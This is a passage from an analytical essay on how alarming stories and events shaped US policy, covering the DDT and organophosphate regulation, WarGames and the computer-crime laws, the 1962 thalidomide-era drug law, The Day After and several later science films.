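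In October 1972 Congress passed the Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act, which covered every pesticide. Manufacturers had to show that a product would not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". That phrase included harm to people, but it also required the EPA to weigh costs and benefits. Only certified applicators, or people they supervised, could use the most dangerous products. A 1975 amendment barred the EPA from testing whether applicators knew how a pesticide could injure someone.

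The next bans were on aldrin and dieldrin, two more chlorinated hydrocarbons that caused cancer in mice. A National Academy of Sciences review concluded that they appeared to pose no threat to human health, but the EPA disagreed and suspended them. An appeals court upheld the decision in April 1975.

### One chemical for the whole class

Davis argues that DDT came to stand for all pesticides, both in politics and in later histories, which is the part-for-whole substitution described earlier. He thinks Carson's readers concluded that DDT was the worst insecticide because of what it did to birds, and that they also worried about cancer. Regulators then looked for chemicals that persisted or caused tumours, and organophosphates passed because they mostly did neither. Hamblin (2015), in *Hidden Consequences of Banning DDT*, a review of Davis's book, suggests that Carson taught people about hidden,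 long-term dangers so well that they paid less attention to immediate ones.

After the EPA moved against DDT in homes and gardens in 1971, Kenneth DuBois, a toxicologist who had worked out how organophosphates attack the nerves, predicted more poisonings from parathion and similar substitutes. He said DDT was the safer choice if human poisoning were the only concern. DDT's manufacturers used the same argument to defend it, which probably made it harder for him to persuade environmentalists.

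By the 1990s, organophosphates were the leading insecticides on American farms. Davis estimates that they may have caused as many as 10,000 poisonings a year in the United States at their peak, and notes that farmworkers were regularly exposed to illegal levels. But he gives no comparable count for the years before the ban, so his estimate doesn't show how much of this harm the ban caused.

### Were farmers switching anyway?

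Davis's own tables of insecticide use make it possible to check this. The totals below add up the chemicals he lists in each chemical family. They cover only farms and leave out products that farmers used in small amounts.

| Year | DDT (million pounds) | All chlorinated hydrocarbons (million pounds) | Organophosphates (million pounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 27.0 | 88.9 | 35.6 |
| 1971 | 14.3 | 68.8 | 58.5 |
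| 1976 | – | 45.5 | 78.3 |
| 1982 | – | 7.6 | 65.5 |
| 1989 | – | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| 2002 | – | 0.9 | 29.3 |

Organophosphate use rose by about 23 million pounds in the five years before the ban and by about 20 million in the next five. Use of methyl parathion, the substitute that worried Ruckelshaus most, more than tripled from 8 million pounds in 1966 to nearly 28 million in 1971, and by 1976 it had fallen to 23 million. If the ban had pushed farmers into using methyl parathion, the increase should have come after the ban.

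Insects' resistance to DDT explains much of the timing of its decline. Houseflies in southern Italy had stopped dying from it by 1947. The EPA put resistance first among the reasons for DDT's decline after 1959, followed by better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions. In its last years, more than 80 percent of the DDT used in the United States went onto cotton. The EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review of the ban requested by Congress, reported that many cotton pests were already resistant. By then, growers were using DDT on no more than about a quarter of the country's cotton acreage. Annual spending on cotton insecticides rose by $38 million after the ban, but the agency attributed only about a sixth of the increase to the loss of DDT.

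Public alarm may also have had some effect on the earlier switch, since several states restricted DDT before 1972 and the Department of Agriculture cancelled many uses from 1967 onwards. But most of the fall in DDT use between 1966 and 1971 was on cotton, which the federal cancellations did not yet cover.

The increase after 1971 came largely from corn. Four organophosphates that farmers used on corn (phorate, disulfoton, fonofos and terbufos) account for about two-thirds of it. They replaced aldrin rather than DDT, and aldrin use had also halved before the EPA acted. The bans probably sped up a change that was already under way and made it harder to reverse.

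The evidence on poisonings is more limited. Ruckelshaus cited a Texas survey that suggested a significant rise in poisonings after organophosphates began to replace the older chemicals. In 1975 the EPA reviewed its own decision and found no large increase in poisonings because of the ban, but it admitted that its data did not allow a detailed comparison.

Davis is more convincing about the neglect of organophosphates than about why farmers switched to them. Their use was growing quickly and everyone who testified knew they were dangerous, yet the EPA did not complete a full review of them until 2006. The 1972 law did apply to them, and in 1974 the EPA set rules on how soon workers could go back into a sprayed field. But unlike a ban, training and warning labels depend on employers and tired workers following instructions.

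This makes *Silent Spring* a less clear case of misdirection than *The Jungle*. Carson wanted less DDT used, so the ban addressed part of the harm she described, whereas the meat law addressed a different harm from the one Sinclair focused on. The influence of Carson's book is also harder to isolate, because the ban came ten years and several lawsuits later, and DDT use was already falling. She probably did more to bring about a formal ban than to reduce DDT use on American fields.

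### What the ban did for birds

The ban helped birds recover. In 1963 the 48 contiguous states had fewer than 500 pairs of bald eagles, according to EDF's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*. In 2021 the Fish and Wildlife Service estimated that they had more than 71,000 pairs. Ospreys off Long Island had been raising 4 young a year, and by the EPA's 1975 review they were raising 26, as the residues in them declined. Brown pelicans also began to breed more successfully on the Pacific, Gulf and Atlantic coasts.

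DDT was a major cause of the earlier declines. Eggshells that collectors gathered before 1945 were noticeably thicker than later ones, and when researchers fed DDE to captive mallards, kestrels and doves, the birds laid eggs with thinner shells. Shells in the wild thickened again after the ban. Other measures also helped, including the Endangered Species Act of 1973. A DDT factory also stopped discharging waste that had reached the Pacific and harmed pelicans. A ban on spraying crops would not have stopped that discharge by itself.

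Davis told Purdue University's *Pesticides’ effects on sustainability* that he agrees the ban was very important. But organophosphates killed birds too. In Argentina in 1996, perhaps 20,000 Swainson's hawks died after farmers sprayed monocrotophos, an organophosphate. Such poisonings leave carcasses in a field, but the eggshell thinning caused by DDT can eliminate a species from a whole region, so the ban may still have dealt with the greater threat to eagles and pelicans. There is no obvious way to weigh the recovery of these birds against the poisoning of farmworkers.

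### Restrictions on organophosphates

Congress finally forced a review with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which required extra protection for children. The EPA had to reassess every limit on pesticide residues in food by August 2006, starting with the most dangerous chemicals. It also had to consider the combined risk from organophosphates, because they harm the body in the same way.

Household uses were among the first to be restricted. Toddlers crawled on treated floors and put their hands in their mouths, so the agency ended most indoor use of chlorpyrifos, the leading organophosphate, in the early 2000s. It also phased out diazinon around homes. Manufacturers withdrew parathion in 2003 and methyl parathion about a decade later. The rules had protected children indoors first, but studies in 2011 added another reason for concern. In one, which followed children whose mothers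 lived in a farming area, California's Salinas Valley, those with the highest exposure before birth scored about seven IQ points lower than those with the lowest.

Chlorpyrifos stayed on farms for another twenty years. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued to get rid of it, and its *EPA Bans Chlorpyrifos on Food Crops* criticizes the delay. After a court order, the EPA banned it on food crops in 2021, but a different court overturned the ban in November 2023. In December 2024 the agency proposed to allow it on eleven crops, including apples, soybeans and wheat, and to end its use on other foods.

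Other countries have gone further. In 2025 the members of the Stockholm Convention, a treaty the United States has never ratified, agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos with some exemptions. The treaty covers pollutants that persist and build up in living things, the properties that had made DDT a target. American farmers can still use malathion and several other organophosphates in 2026, the deadline Congress set for the EPA's latest review of older pesticides.

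## WarGames: a film about nuclear automation and a law about hackers

Sinclair and Carson wrote about damage that was already happening, but *WarGames*, a thriller that opened on June 3, 1983, was about a computer starting a nuclear war, which had never happened. By the end of 1986, President Reagan had signed a directive on computer security and two laws against hacking, but none of them dealt with how the United States decides to launch a missile.

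### What the writers had in mind

The film opens with two officers in an underground missile base who receive an order to launch. One of them can't bring himself to turn his key, and the other points a gun at him. The order is a test, and so many crews fail it that a computer specialist proposes taking humans "out of the loop" and giving the job to a machine. *Is this a game, or is it real?* (Mandel, 2021) describes how this machine fights World War III as a game all day and looks for ways to improve its score. David Lightman, a teenager hunting for unreleased video games, reaches it by phone, guesses the password "Joshua" and chooses Global Thermonuclear War. Officers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistake the simulated Soviet attack on their screens for a real one. The machine then tries to launch the missiles itself, and stops only after David has it play noughts and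 crosses until it learns that some games have no winner.

Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes wrote the script. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan*, Lasker says its message about nuclear weapons was "don't get humans out of the loop". He recalls that NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, loved it. Hartinger told the writers that the Defense Department was always pressing him to remove people to make the system faster, and that there had already been false alarms. In November 1979, for example, NORAD's screens had shown a mass Soviet attack because exercise data had got into the live system.

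Lasker gave this interview decades after the laws passed, so the film is better evidence of what he intended. Its first scene and its ending both support his account. Hacking was a smaller part of the plan. The writers started with a delinquent too clever for his own good, and settled on a computer break-in once they learned that computers were connected over phone lines.

### Four days in June

Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties, and he arranged for them to see the film at Camp David on June 4. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that everyone sat in silence at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" She meant a computer fault almost starting a nuclear war. The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, but he was talking about the scene in which David uses the ring-pull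 from a drinks can to make a free payphone call.

The journalist Fred Kaplan pieced together what happened next from interviews and papers in the Reagan Library. His article *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), reposted by the blog Cybersecurity Caucus, describes a White House meeting on June 8 about nuclear arms talks, with 16 members of Congress present. Reagan put down his index cards, retold the film's plot, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) quotes a further question from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, about whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. A week later Vessey reported back, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

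The public focus shifted inside the government before most of the country had seen the film, whereas it usually shifts among reviewers and reporters. Nancy Reagan had asked about a nuclear accident, and her husband raised the film at a meeting about nuclear weapons, yet Vessey's staff investigated hacking. They passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense whose job covered military command systems as well as communications. He could have looked into false alarms too, but he had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, and he knew a great deal about breaking into computers.

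### The directive and the NSA

Kaplan writes that the president's question set off 15 months of memos and meetings, which ended when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on September 17, 1984. But a CIA note from September 1983 describes the work as a rewrite of a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The note accompanies an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The NSA had prepared the first draft for a working group that met on August 29. The CIA officer considered the addition of computers a significant change of scope and the NSA's role controversial. The film may explain why officials took up the old policy that summer and extended it to computers, but they already had a text to start from, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

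The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), required agencies to secure any system that handled classified information and to protect other sensitive information in proportion to the threat. A steering group of senior officials, most of them from the cabinet, oversaw the work. The NSA's director became "National Manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and to approve all security standards and equipment. One passage of the published text is redacted, but the rest does not mention nuclear weapons or human control.

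Kaplan overstates the directive's reach when he argues in *Dark Territory* that Latham's wording would have put every computer in America under the NSA's gaze. The directive told the government to encourage, advise and sometimes assist private companies, and it gave the NSA no right to examine another department's facilities without permission.

The limits of "sensitive" information were harder to define. In October 1986 the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) extended protection to a very broad range of government data, including economic and agricultural information. Around the same time, government agents visited commercial database companies to ask about foreign customers. Companies and librarians protested, and the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

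By then Congress was considering a bill of its own. *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), testimony from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, found that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose. The two sides mostly disagreed about who should be in charge. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas did not want a spy agency chartered to watch only foreigners to have any part in Americans' daily lives. At the end of 1987, Congress passed the Computer Security Act, which put a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, in charge of setting standards for unclassified federal computers. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems and could advise on the rest.

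### Real hackers arrive

The media scholar Stephanie Schulte calls the press reaction to the film a "media panic". In a passage that Mandel quotes, she writes that every major American news organization asked officials whether the "WarGames scenario" could happen. Schulte argues that journalists and politicians came to see computer networks much as they saw teenagers, as full of promise but in need of adult supervision. Her research is good evidence of what reporters asked, but weaker evidence of what the public feared. The reporters' question could have drawn attention to either danger in the plot, the break-in or the machine that nobody can stop.

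Reporters soon had real hackers to write about. That summer the FBI caught the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had named themselves after their area code. They had broken into computers at several places, including the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. The case gave the film a real event about hackers, similar to the focusing events that Birkland describes.

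A House subcommittee under Dan Glickman of Kansas held three days of hearings that autumn and showed a clip from the film. The first witness was Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. When a congressman asked when he had begun to question the ethics of what he was doing, Patrick answered, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), the 414s had created an account at Los Alamos and named it "Joshua". They got in because the laboratory had never changed a password printed in the manufacturer's manual.

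Less than a day before the first hearing, on September 26, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The Soviet Union kept the incident secret, so nobody at the hearing could have known that what the writers feared had just come close to happening.

After the hearings, the subcommittee also concluded that the greatest danger to computers came from staff with authorised access, despite the media attention to outsiders. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed in *Computer Crime* (1986), a study for Congress, which called the hacker issue "frequently blown out of proportion" and judged that teenage break-ins had usually done little damage or could have been prevented by simple safeguards. The reaction to *WarGames* thus shifted attention from nuclear automation to computer security, and the teenage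 hacker then came to stand for computer crime in general.

### What the adviser wanted

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had been warning about computer intrusion since the 1960s. He became an adviser on the film after Lasker started haunting RAND's library. NORAD said its computers had no contact with the outside world, but Ware told the writers that this was nonsense, because staff often left a line open so that they could work from home at the weekend. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, points out in MEL Magazine that the Defense Department had ignored Ware for years, and then heard his warning again from a president who had watched a film. (David Kirby, who studies scientists who advise on films, calls this "the WarGames effect".)

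Judged by Ware's aims, the directive was a partial success. In October 1983 he told Glickman's subcommittee that "the big threat" in the commercial world was "people within the system themselves". He also complained that Congress had not acted on most of what a federal privacy commission had recommended in the late 1970s. Neither the directive nor the hacking laws did much about privacy.

### Old bills and a new emphasis

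Federal bills on computer crime predated the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced the first in 1977, after auditors found 69 computer-related crimes in federal programmes, with losses of more than $2 million. The bill stalled, largely because other members thought it expanded federal jurisdiction too far. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a later version, held on September 23, 1982, nearly nine months before the film opened.

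Interest then rose quickly. Congress considered at least ten measures in 1983 and 1984, and the Office of Technology Assessment traced some of the motivation "to finally take action" to publicity about hackers. Earlier bills had dealt largely with people who used a computer to commit fraud, but the one that passed in October 1984, by Representative William Hughes of New Jersey, focused on trespass, which is what David commits in the film. It made unauthorised access to classified information a felony, and unauthorised access to the records of banks or the federal government a lesser offence. Two clauses that would have covered private companies more widely were dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

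Congress may have chosen trespass partly because of the film and the 414s. But that choice also limited the law to particular kinds of information, which would have helped answer the old complaint about federal jurisdiction. Congress would probably have passed some computer crime law in the 1980s without *WarGames*, since many states were already passing their own. The film more likely influenced the law's timing than its wording, though its effect on the timing is hard to separate from that of the 414s.

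The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 rewrote and extended the 1984 provisions. It added offences for computer fraud, damaging data and trafficking in passwords. It also removed a phrase covering people who were allowed to use a computer but used it for an improper purpose. Congress kept a vaguer offence, obtaining information by "exceeding authorized access", which caused trouble later.

### How the Act grew and then shrank

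Over the next two decades, Congress repeatedly amended the Act to allow civil lawsuits, increase penalties and cover any private computer used in interstate commerce, which came to mean almost every computer with an internet connection. The Parallax's *Where did the CFAA come from, and where is it going?* explains that, on a broad reading, it could be a federal crime to lie about your age on a website whose terms set an age limit. It adds that researchers who tested websites for Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, also risked prosecution.

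The best-known case was against Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist whom prosecutors charged after he downloaded academic articles in bulk. He faced up to 35 years in prison and more than $1 million in fines, and died by suicide in 2013 before his trial. Members of Congress twice introduced Aaron's Law, a bill to protect people who merely broke a website's terms of service, but it failed both times. Large software companies opposed changes to the Act, according to The Parallax.

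The Supreme Court narrowed the Act instead. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The government argued that he had exceeded his authorised access, but the court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Barrett (2021), in *Van Buren v. United States*, wrote for the majority that people break this part of the Act when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases. They do not break it by looking at information they are entitled to see, even with a bad motive. The law professor Orin Kerr, in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, compares this test to asking whether a gate is up or down. The court did not settle whether the gate has to be a technical barrier or could be a written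 rule. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith.

*Van Buren* protects employees who break petty rules at work, but it also puts many dishonest insiders out of the Act's reach. Prosecutors can still use other laws against them, such as those on bribery and fraud. But in 1984 Glickman's subcommittee had identified insiders as the greatest threat, and the law that followed now applies mainly to people who, like David, get into systems they have no right to enter.

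### Who decides to launch

Two people close to the film disagree about whether it affected nuclear policy. Weinberg says Reagan's views on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union were settled long before and that no film changed them, though he thinks *WarGames* strengthened the president's wish to get rid of the weapons. His denial doesn't contradict Kaplan's account, which is about computer security. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, credits the film with much more. He told MEL Magazine that both superpowers took systems offline afterwards and that "more humans were put in the loop". He cites no order or document, and the published directive contains no such measures.

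In 1984, a rule requiring human control of nuclear launches would mostly have formalized existing US practice, since only the president could order a launch and officers had to carry it out. The rule would therefore have been easy to adopt, but perhaps less urgent than protecting computers that teenagers could enter with a printed password. The Soviet Union went further towards automation. In 1985 it began operating Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in a bunker launch the remaining missiles if their leaders were dead. Its designers had considered leaving out the officers. A war started by a machine's error could kill far more people than hacking ever has, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such a war was.

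The United States did not make human control a prominent public commitment until almost forty years after the film. In 2021 a federal commission on AI urged the government to affirm publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In the summer of 2022 the United States, Britain and France did so in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and described the commitment as long-standing policy. That October, in its Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use the weapons. Lasker used the same phrase, but military officers were using it before he wrote the film, as Hartinger's remarks show. The commission's advice and the spread of AI explain the timing much better than *WarGames* does.

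On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is narrower than the American promise of 2022, which also covered the information on which the decision rests. In the film, humans at NORAD still make the decisions when the false attack appears on their screens, and they nearly retaliate because they believe it is real.

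Congress has been slow to turn these statements into binding law. A 2023 bill would have barred federal money for a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. The defence act of December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders, but it set no penalty. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and the United States voted against it.

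## Thalidomide, The Day After and other cases that test the pattern

*The Jungle*, *Silent Spring* and *WarGames* are poor evidence of how often stories misfire, because people remember them partly for having misfired. Suppose 100 alarming novels and films come out. Eighty lead to no law, fifteen lead to the law their authors wanted, and five misfire by leading to a different one. The misfires are then one in twenty of all the stories and a quarter of those that led to a law. But if historians retell four of the misfires, three of the successes and none of the other eighty, a reader knows seven cases, four of them misfires, and concludes that stories usually misfire.

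A full list of such stories would be hard to compile, because a film that changed nothing leaves historians little evidence. The cases below aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common the pattern is, but they can test explanations for it. One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that a vivid story always draws lawmakers towards the wrong danger.

### Thalidomide and the price of drugs

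In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on the drug industry. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traces the investigation to his interest in drug prices. Of about 1,300 drug makers, 22 dominated the market. Several rival antibiotics had cost exactly the same for almost a decade, $5.10 for sixteen tablets.

Kefauver's main remedy was a change in patent law. His 1961 bill would have required companies to license new drugs to competitors after three years, in return for a royalty. It would also have made companies prove that their drugs worked, because, as the FDA notes, he thought extravagant advertising misled patients. The industry lobbied hard against the bill, and by early summer 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed the licensing clause and weakened much of the rest.

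Meanwhile the William S. Merrell Company was trying to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. The drug was a sedative that some pregnant women took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve it because the company's evidence of safety was mostly anecdotal. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected at least 10,000 children in Europe. On July 15, 1962, the *Washington Post* ran a front-page article by Morton Mintz headlined "Heroine of FDA Keeps Bad Drug Off Market". By most accounts, Kefauver's staff had tipped Mintz off. Capital & Main, a news site, treats the article as the turning point for Kefauver's bill.

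The Kennedy administration and the Senate quickly restored several of the measures that the committee had weakened. Nobody in either chamber voted against the final bill, and Kennedy signed it on October 10. According to notes to an oral history at the National Library of Medicine, Congress would probably have passed nothing without thalidomide. The timing supports that judgment about as strongly as evidence of this kind can, since the bill had stalled for more than a year and then passed within three months of a front-page story.

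The law required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked. The FDA now had to approve a drug before a company could sell it, whereas under the 1938 law a company could start selling if the agency didn't object in time. Researchers generally had to get patients' consent before testing drugs on them. The law left out compulsory licensing, which Kefauver had tried and failed to restore on the Senate floor in August.

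The law was misdirected when judged by Kefauver's main aim of lowering drug prices, but lobbying had more to do with that than the story of babies injured by thalidomide did. The committee had dropped the licensing clause before Mintz's article appeared, when few people outside Washington were following the bill. Public alarm failed to bring the clause back, but it saved much of what remained.

The law also matched the public's alarm surprisingly poorly. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a requirement to prove that drugs work would not have kept it off the market. Kelsey had already kept it off under the old law's safety rules. The new controls on experimental drugs were more relevant. Capital & Main counts fewer than 50 American cases of thalidomide birth defects and attributes them to samples the company had given doctors. The proof requirement passed largely because Kefauver's staff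 had already written it, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

The rule was still valuable. When the FDA applied the new standard to medicines it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found roughly 1,050 of about 3,400 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs each year and cost patients more than it saved them. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries.

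Some antibiotic prices did fall after the hearings, and regulators later found that manufacturers had fixed those prices. But Congress was slow to return to drug prices in general. In 1984 it passed a law that made it easier to sell cheap copies of drugs whose patents had expired. Only in 2022 did it let Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, negotiate some drug prices. The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, 66 years after Kefauver's first hearing.

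### An audience of 100 million

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, had a far larger audience than any other story discussed so far, but it produced no law. About 100 million Americans watched it on ABC on November 20, 1983, according to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's reception. Sixty-two percent of households with a television on at the time were watching it.

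ABC described *The Day After* as apolitical, like a public service announcement about what nuclear war would do to ordinary people. But its director, Nicholas Meyer, told reporters that the network was paying a fortune to "call Ronald Reagan a liar", referring to the administration's suggestion that Americans could survive a nuclear war. One defence official had recommended ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said that everyone would make it "if there are enough shovels to go around". The film's writer, Edward Hume, published a list of his main sources, and none of them supported that view. The film was therefore meant to warn against both nuclear war and the belief that it was survivable.

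Several organisations were able to make use of The Day After, whereas packinghouse workers had none that could do the same with Sinclair's novel. Activists were campaigning for a nuclear freeze, an agreement by both superpowers to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. They got hold of advance copies of the film, organised viewing parties and promoted a telephone number, 800-NUCLEAR. Members of one group, Physicians for Social Responsibility, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast.

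The White House also prepared for the film. In a memo titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983) warned the president's counsellor, Edwin Meese, that the film could have "a significant effect on public opinion" and that the administration needed a suitable posture. As soon as the film ended, Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC. He agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that American policy had been preventing it for decades.

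### What the surveys measured

Researchers knew weeks ahead that *The Day After* would be broadcast, so they could question people in advance, which is rarely possible when a story becomes famous unexpectedly. In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) report random national telephone surveys conducted that evening, some before the film and some after. Views on weapons and nuclear war hardly changed. The one surprise was a rise in support for Reagan, which they call a "rally-round-the-flag" effect.

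Other studies followed people for longer. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of them and cited fourteen papers that found no effect on the policies people preferred, including their opinions on arms control and defence spending. This null result is hard to dismiss because it held in samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, with people questioned anywhere from minutes to months afterwards.

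The film did have other effects. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, two political scientists whose survey Fiske covers, found that people became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own chances of survival. Meyer seems to have succeeded on this narrower point, since the talk of shovels had encouraged optimism about these things. People also thought about nuclear war more often, especially those with less education, though the effect faded within several weeks.

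*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) disputes the view that the film had little effect. Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. Respondents had become less hopeful of surviving a nuclear war and less keen to survive one. They also felt less able to do anything to prevent it, yet more of them intended to take part in anti-nuclear activity. Fiske had found essentially no effect on people's sense of political power or on how likely they thought war was, but Schofield and Pavelchak report changes in both.

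Many of these changes appeared in people who had not watched the film. The publicity may have done as much as the broadcast, in which case a study that compares viewers with non-viewers will miss much of the effect. Or something else may have been responsible. On November 23, three days after the broadcast, the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva as new American missiles arrived in Europe, and anyone surveyed after that was also reacting to the news. The surveys from the evening of the broadcast avoid this problem, but they show only people's first reactions.

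People also seem to have done less than they intended. Overpeck writes that the White House switchboard needed a day to tally its calls, but Fiske found no flood of calls or letters to the government. People who contacted anti-nuclear groups mostly wanted information.

Timing may explain some of this. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) collected 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 and found that the share of Americans who expected a nuclear war peaked in 1982, the year before the film. (The questions asked about different periods, so the trend is approximate.) According to Fiske, about 77 percent already supported a mutual freeze, so the film could not have raised support much further. The Senate had also defeated a freeze resolution just before the broadcast, so activists had already lost their best chance of a vote when 100 million people watched the film.

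### The viewer at Camp David

Reagan had watched the film on October 10. In his diary, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*). Mental Floss quotes more of the entry, in which he wrote that he didn't know whether the film would help the "anti-nukes". His own reaction was that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war".

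In *The Day After*, Craig (2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan did speak more gently about the Soviet Union from January 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But much else happened that autumn. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. In early November Soviet commanders came close to mistaking a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations for an attack. That same month Reagan was briefed on American plans for nuclear war.

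Overpeck finds that the film had no immediate effect on policy. By his account, it convinced Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war, so he wanted faster research on missile defence, which he had announced the previous March. He also went ahead with the new missiles in Europe. Gizmodo similarly concludes that Reagan took the film as support for what he was already doing. His diary fits this reading better than Craig's. He was badly shaken but drew a conclusion he already believed, which is also what Fiske found among ordinary viewers.

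*The Day After* doesn't count as misdirection, because no rule followed that could have targeted the wrong problem. The film conveyed the danger to Reagan, but it didn't change the remedy he favoured.

### Films that get the credit

David Kirby has done the most to explain how films might have the effects their scientific advisers intend. He coined the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that a film shows working in its fictional world, and he interviewed scientists and film-makers about their work together for *Lab Coats in Hollywood* (2011). Some scientists advise on films because they want the public to take a danger they study seriously. They try to make the disaster look plausible but preventable, usually by the kind of research they do. Kirby's interviews are good evidence of what the advisers hoped for and how they changed scripts, but weaker evidence of how governments responded,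 since a scientist who spent months on a film would like to think it mattered.

The asteroid films of 1998 are a popular example. In *Deep Impact*, which had astronomers among its advisers, a comet fragment hits the Atlantic. In *Armageddon*, oil drillers blow up an asteroid. A 2013 Breaking Defense opinion piece credits the two films with congressional hearings, a rise in NASA's search budget from $1.5 million to $3 million, and a new NASA office for objects that pass near the Earth. The timing fits, at least for the first film. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* reported that a House subcommittee called astronomers to testify in May 1998, while *Deep Impact* was in cinemas and before *Armageddon* was released.

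Other events also contributed. Supercluster, a space magazine, dates NASA's observation programme to before the films and traces it to an asteroid that passed the Earth unnoticed in 1989. In 1994 astronomers watched fragments of a comet strike Jupiter. In March 1998, two months before *Deep Impact* opened, astronomers announced that an asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the warning a day later. The films may have increased attendance at the hearing and made the budget request easier to grant, but the extra $1.5 million was only about one percent of what *Armageddon* cost to make.

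*Contagion* (2011), made with scientific advice from the virologist Ian Lipkin, follows a new virus from its first victim to the vaccine. Its best-known influence was on Matt Hancock, then Britain's health secretary. In a February 2021 radio interview, he said the film had taught him that the worst arguments start once a vaccine exists, over who gets it first, so he had pressed for enough doses for the whole country. He didn't claim that the film was his main source of advice, and he had an incentive to tell a flattering story because the vaccine programme was going well. Even if his account is accurate, the film helped with one decision during the pandemic but did much less to prepare anyone before it began.

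*The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-disaster at a nuclear power plant and the company that hides its causes, opened on March 16, 1979. In one scene an expert warns that an accident could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. Twelve days later a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Large protests followed, and regulators tightened the rules on training, equipment and emergency plans. The film probably helped people picture what was happening inside the plant, but the accident would have caused alarm anyway, and twelve days is too short to show what the film would have done alone. Utilities had also already cut back sharply on orders for new reactors since the mid-1970s. The film's influence on *The Day After* is easier to establish, since Overpeck reports that it gave Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive, the idea.

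### What the successes had in common

| Story | What its makers wanted people to fear | What followed | Did the response match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kefauver's hearings and the thalidomide reports | High prices; useless and oversold drugs | A 1962 law on testing and proof | On useless drugs, but not on prices |
| *The Day After* | Nuclear war and the belief that people could survive it | A few weeks of attention; no measurable change in policy views | No new rule to judge |
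| *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* | Impacts from space (at least for *Deep Impact*'s advisers) | A hearing, a larger search budget and a new office | Yes, on a small scale; the films were one cause among several |
| *Contagion* | A pandemic | A British minister cited it on vaccine orders | In part, by his own account |
| *The China Syndrome* | Reactor accidents and cover-ups | Tighter safety rules after Three Mile Island | Yes, but nobody can separate the film from the accident |

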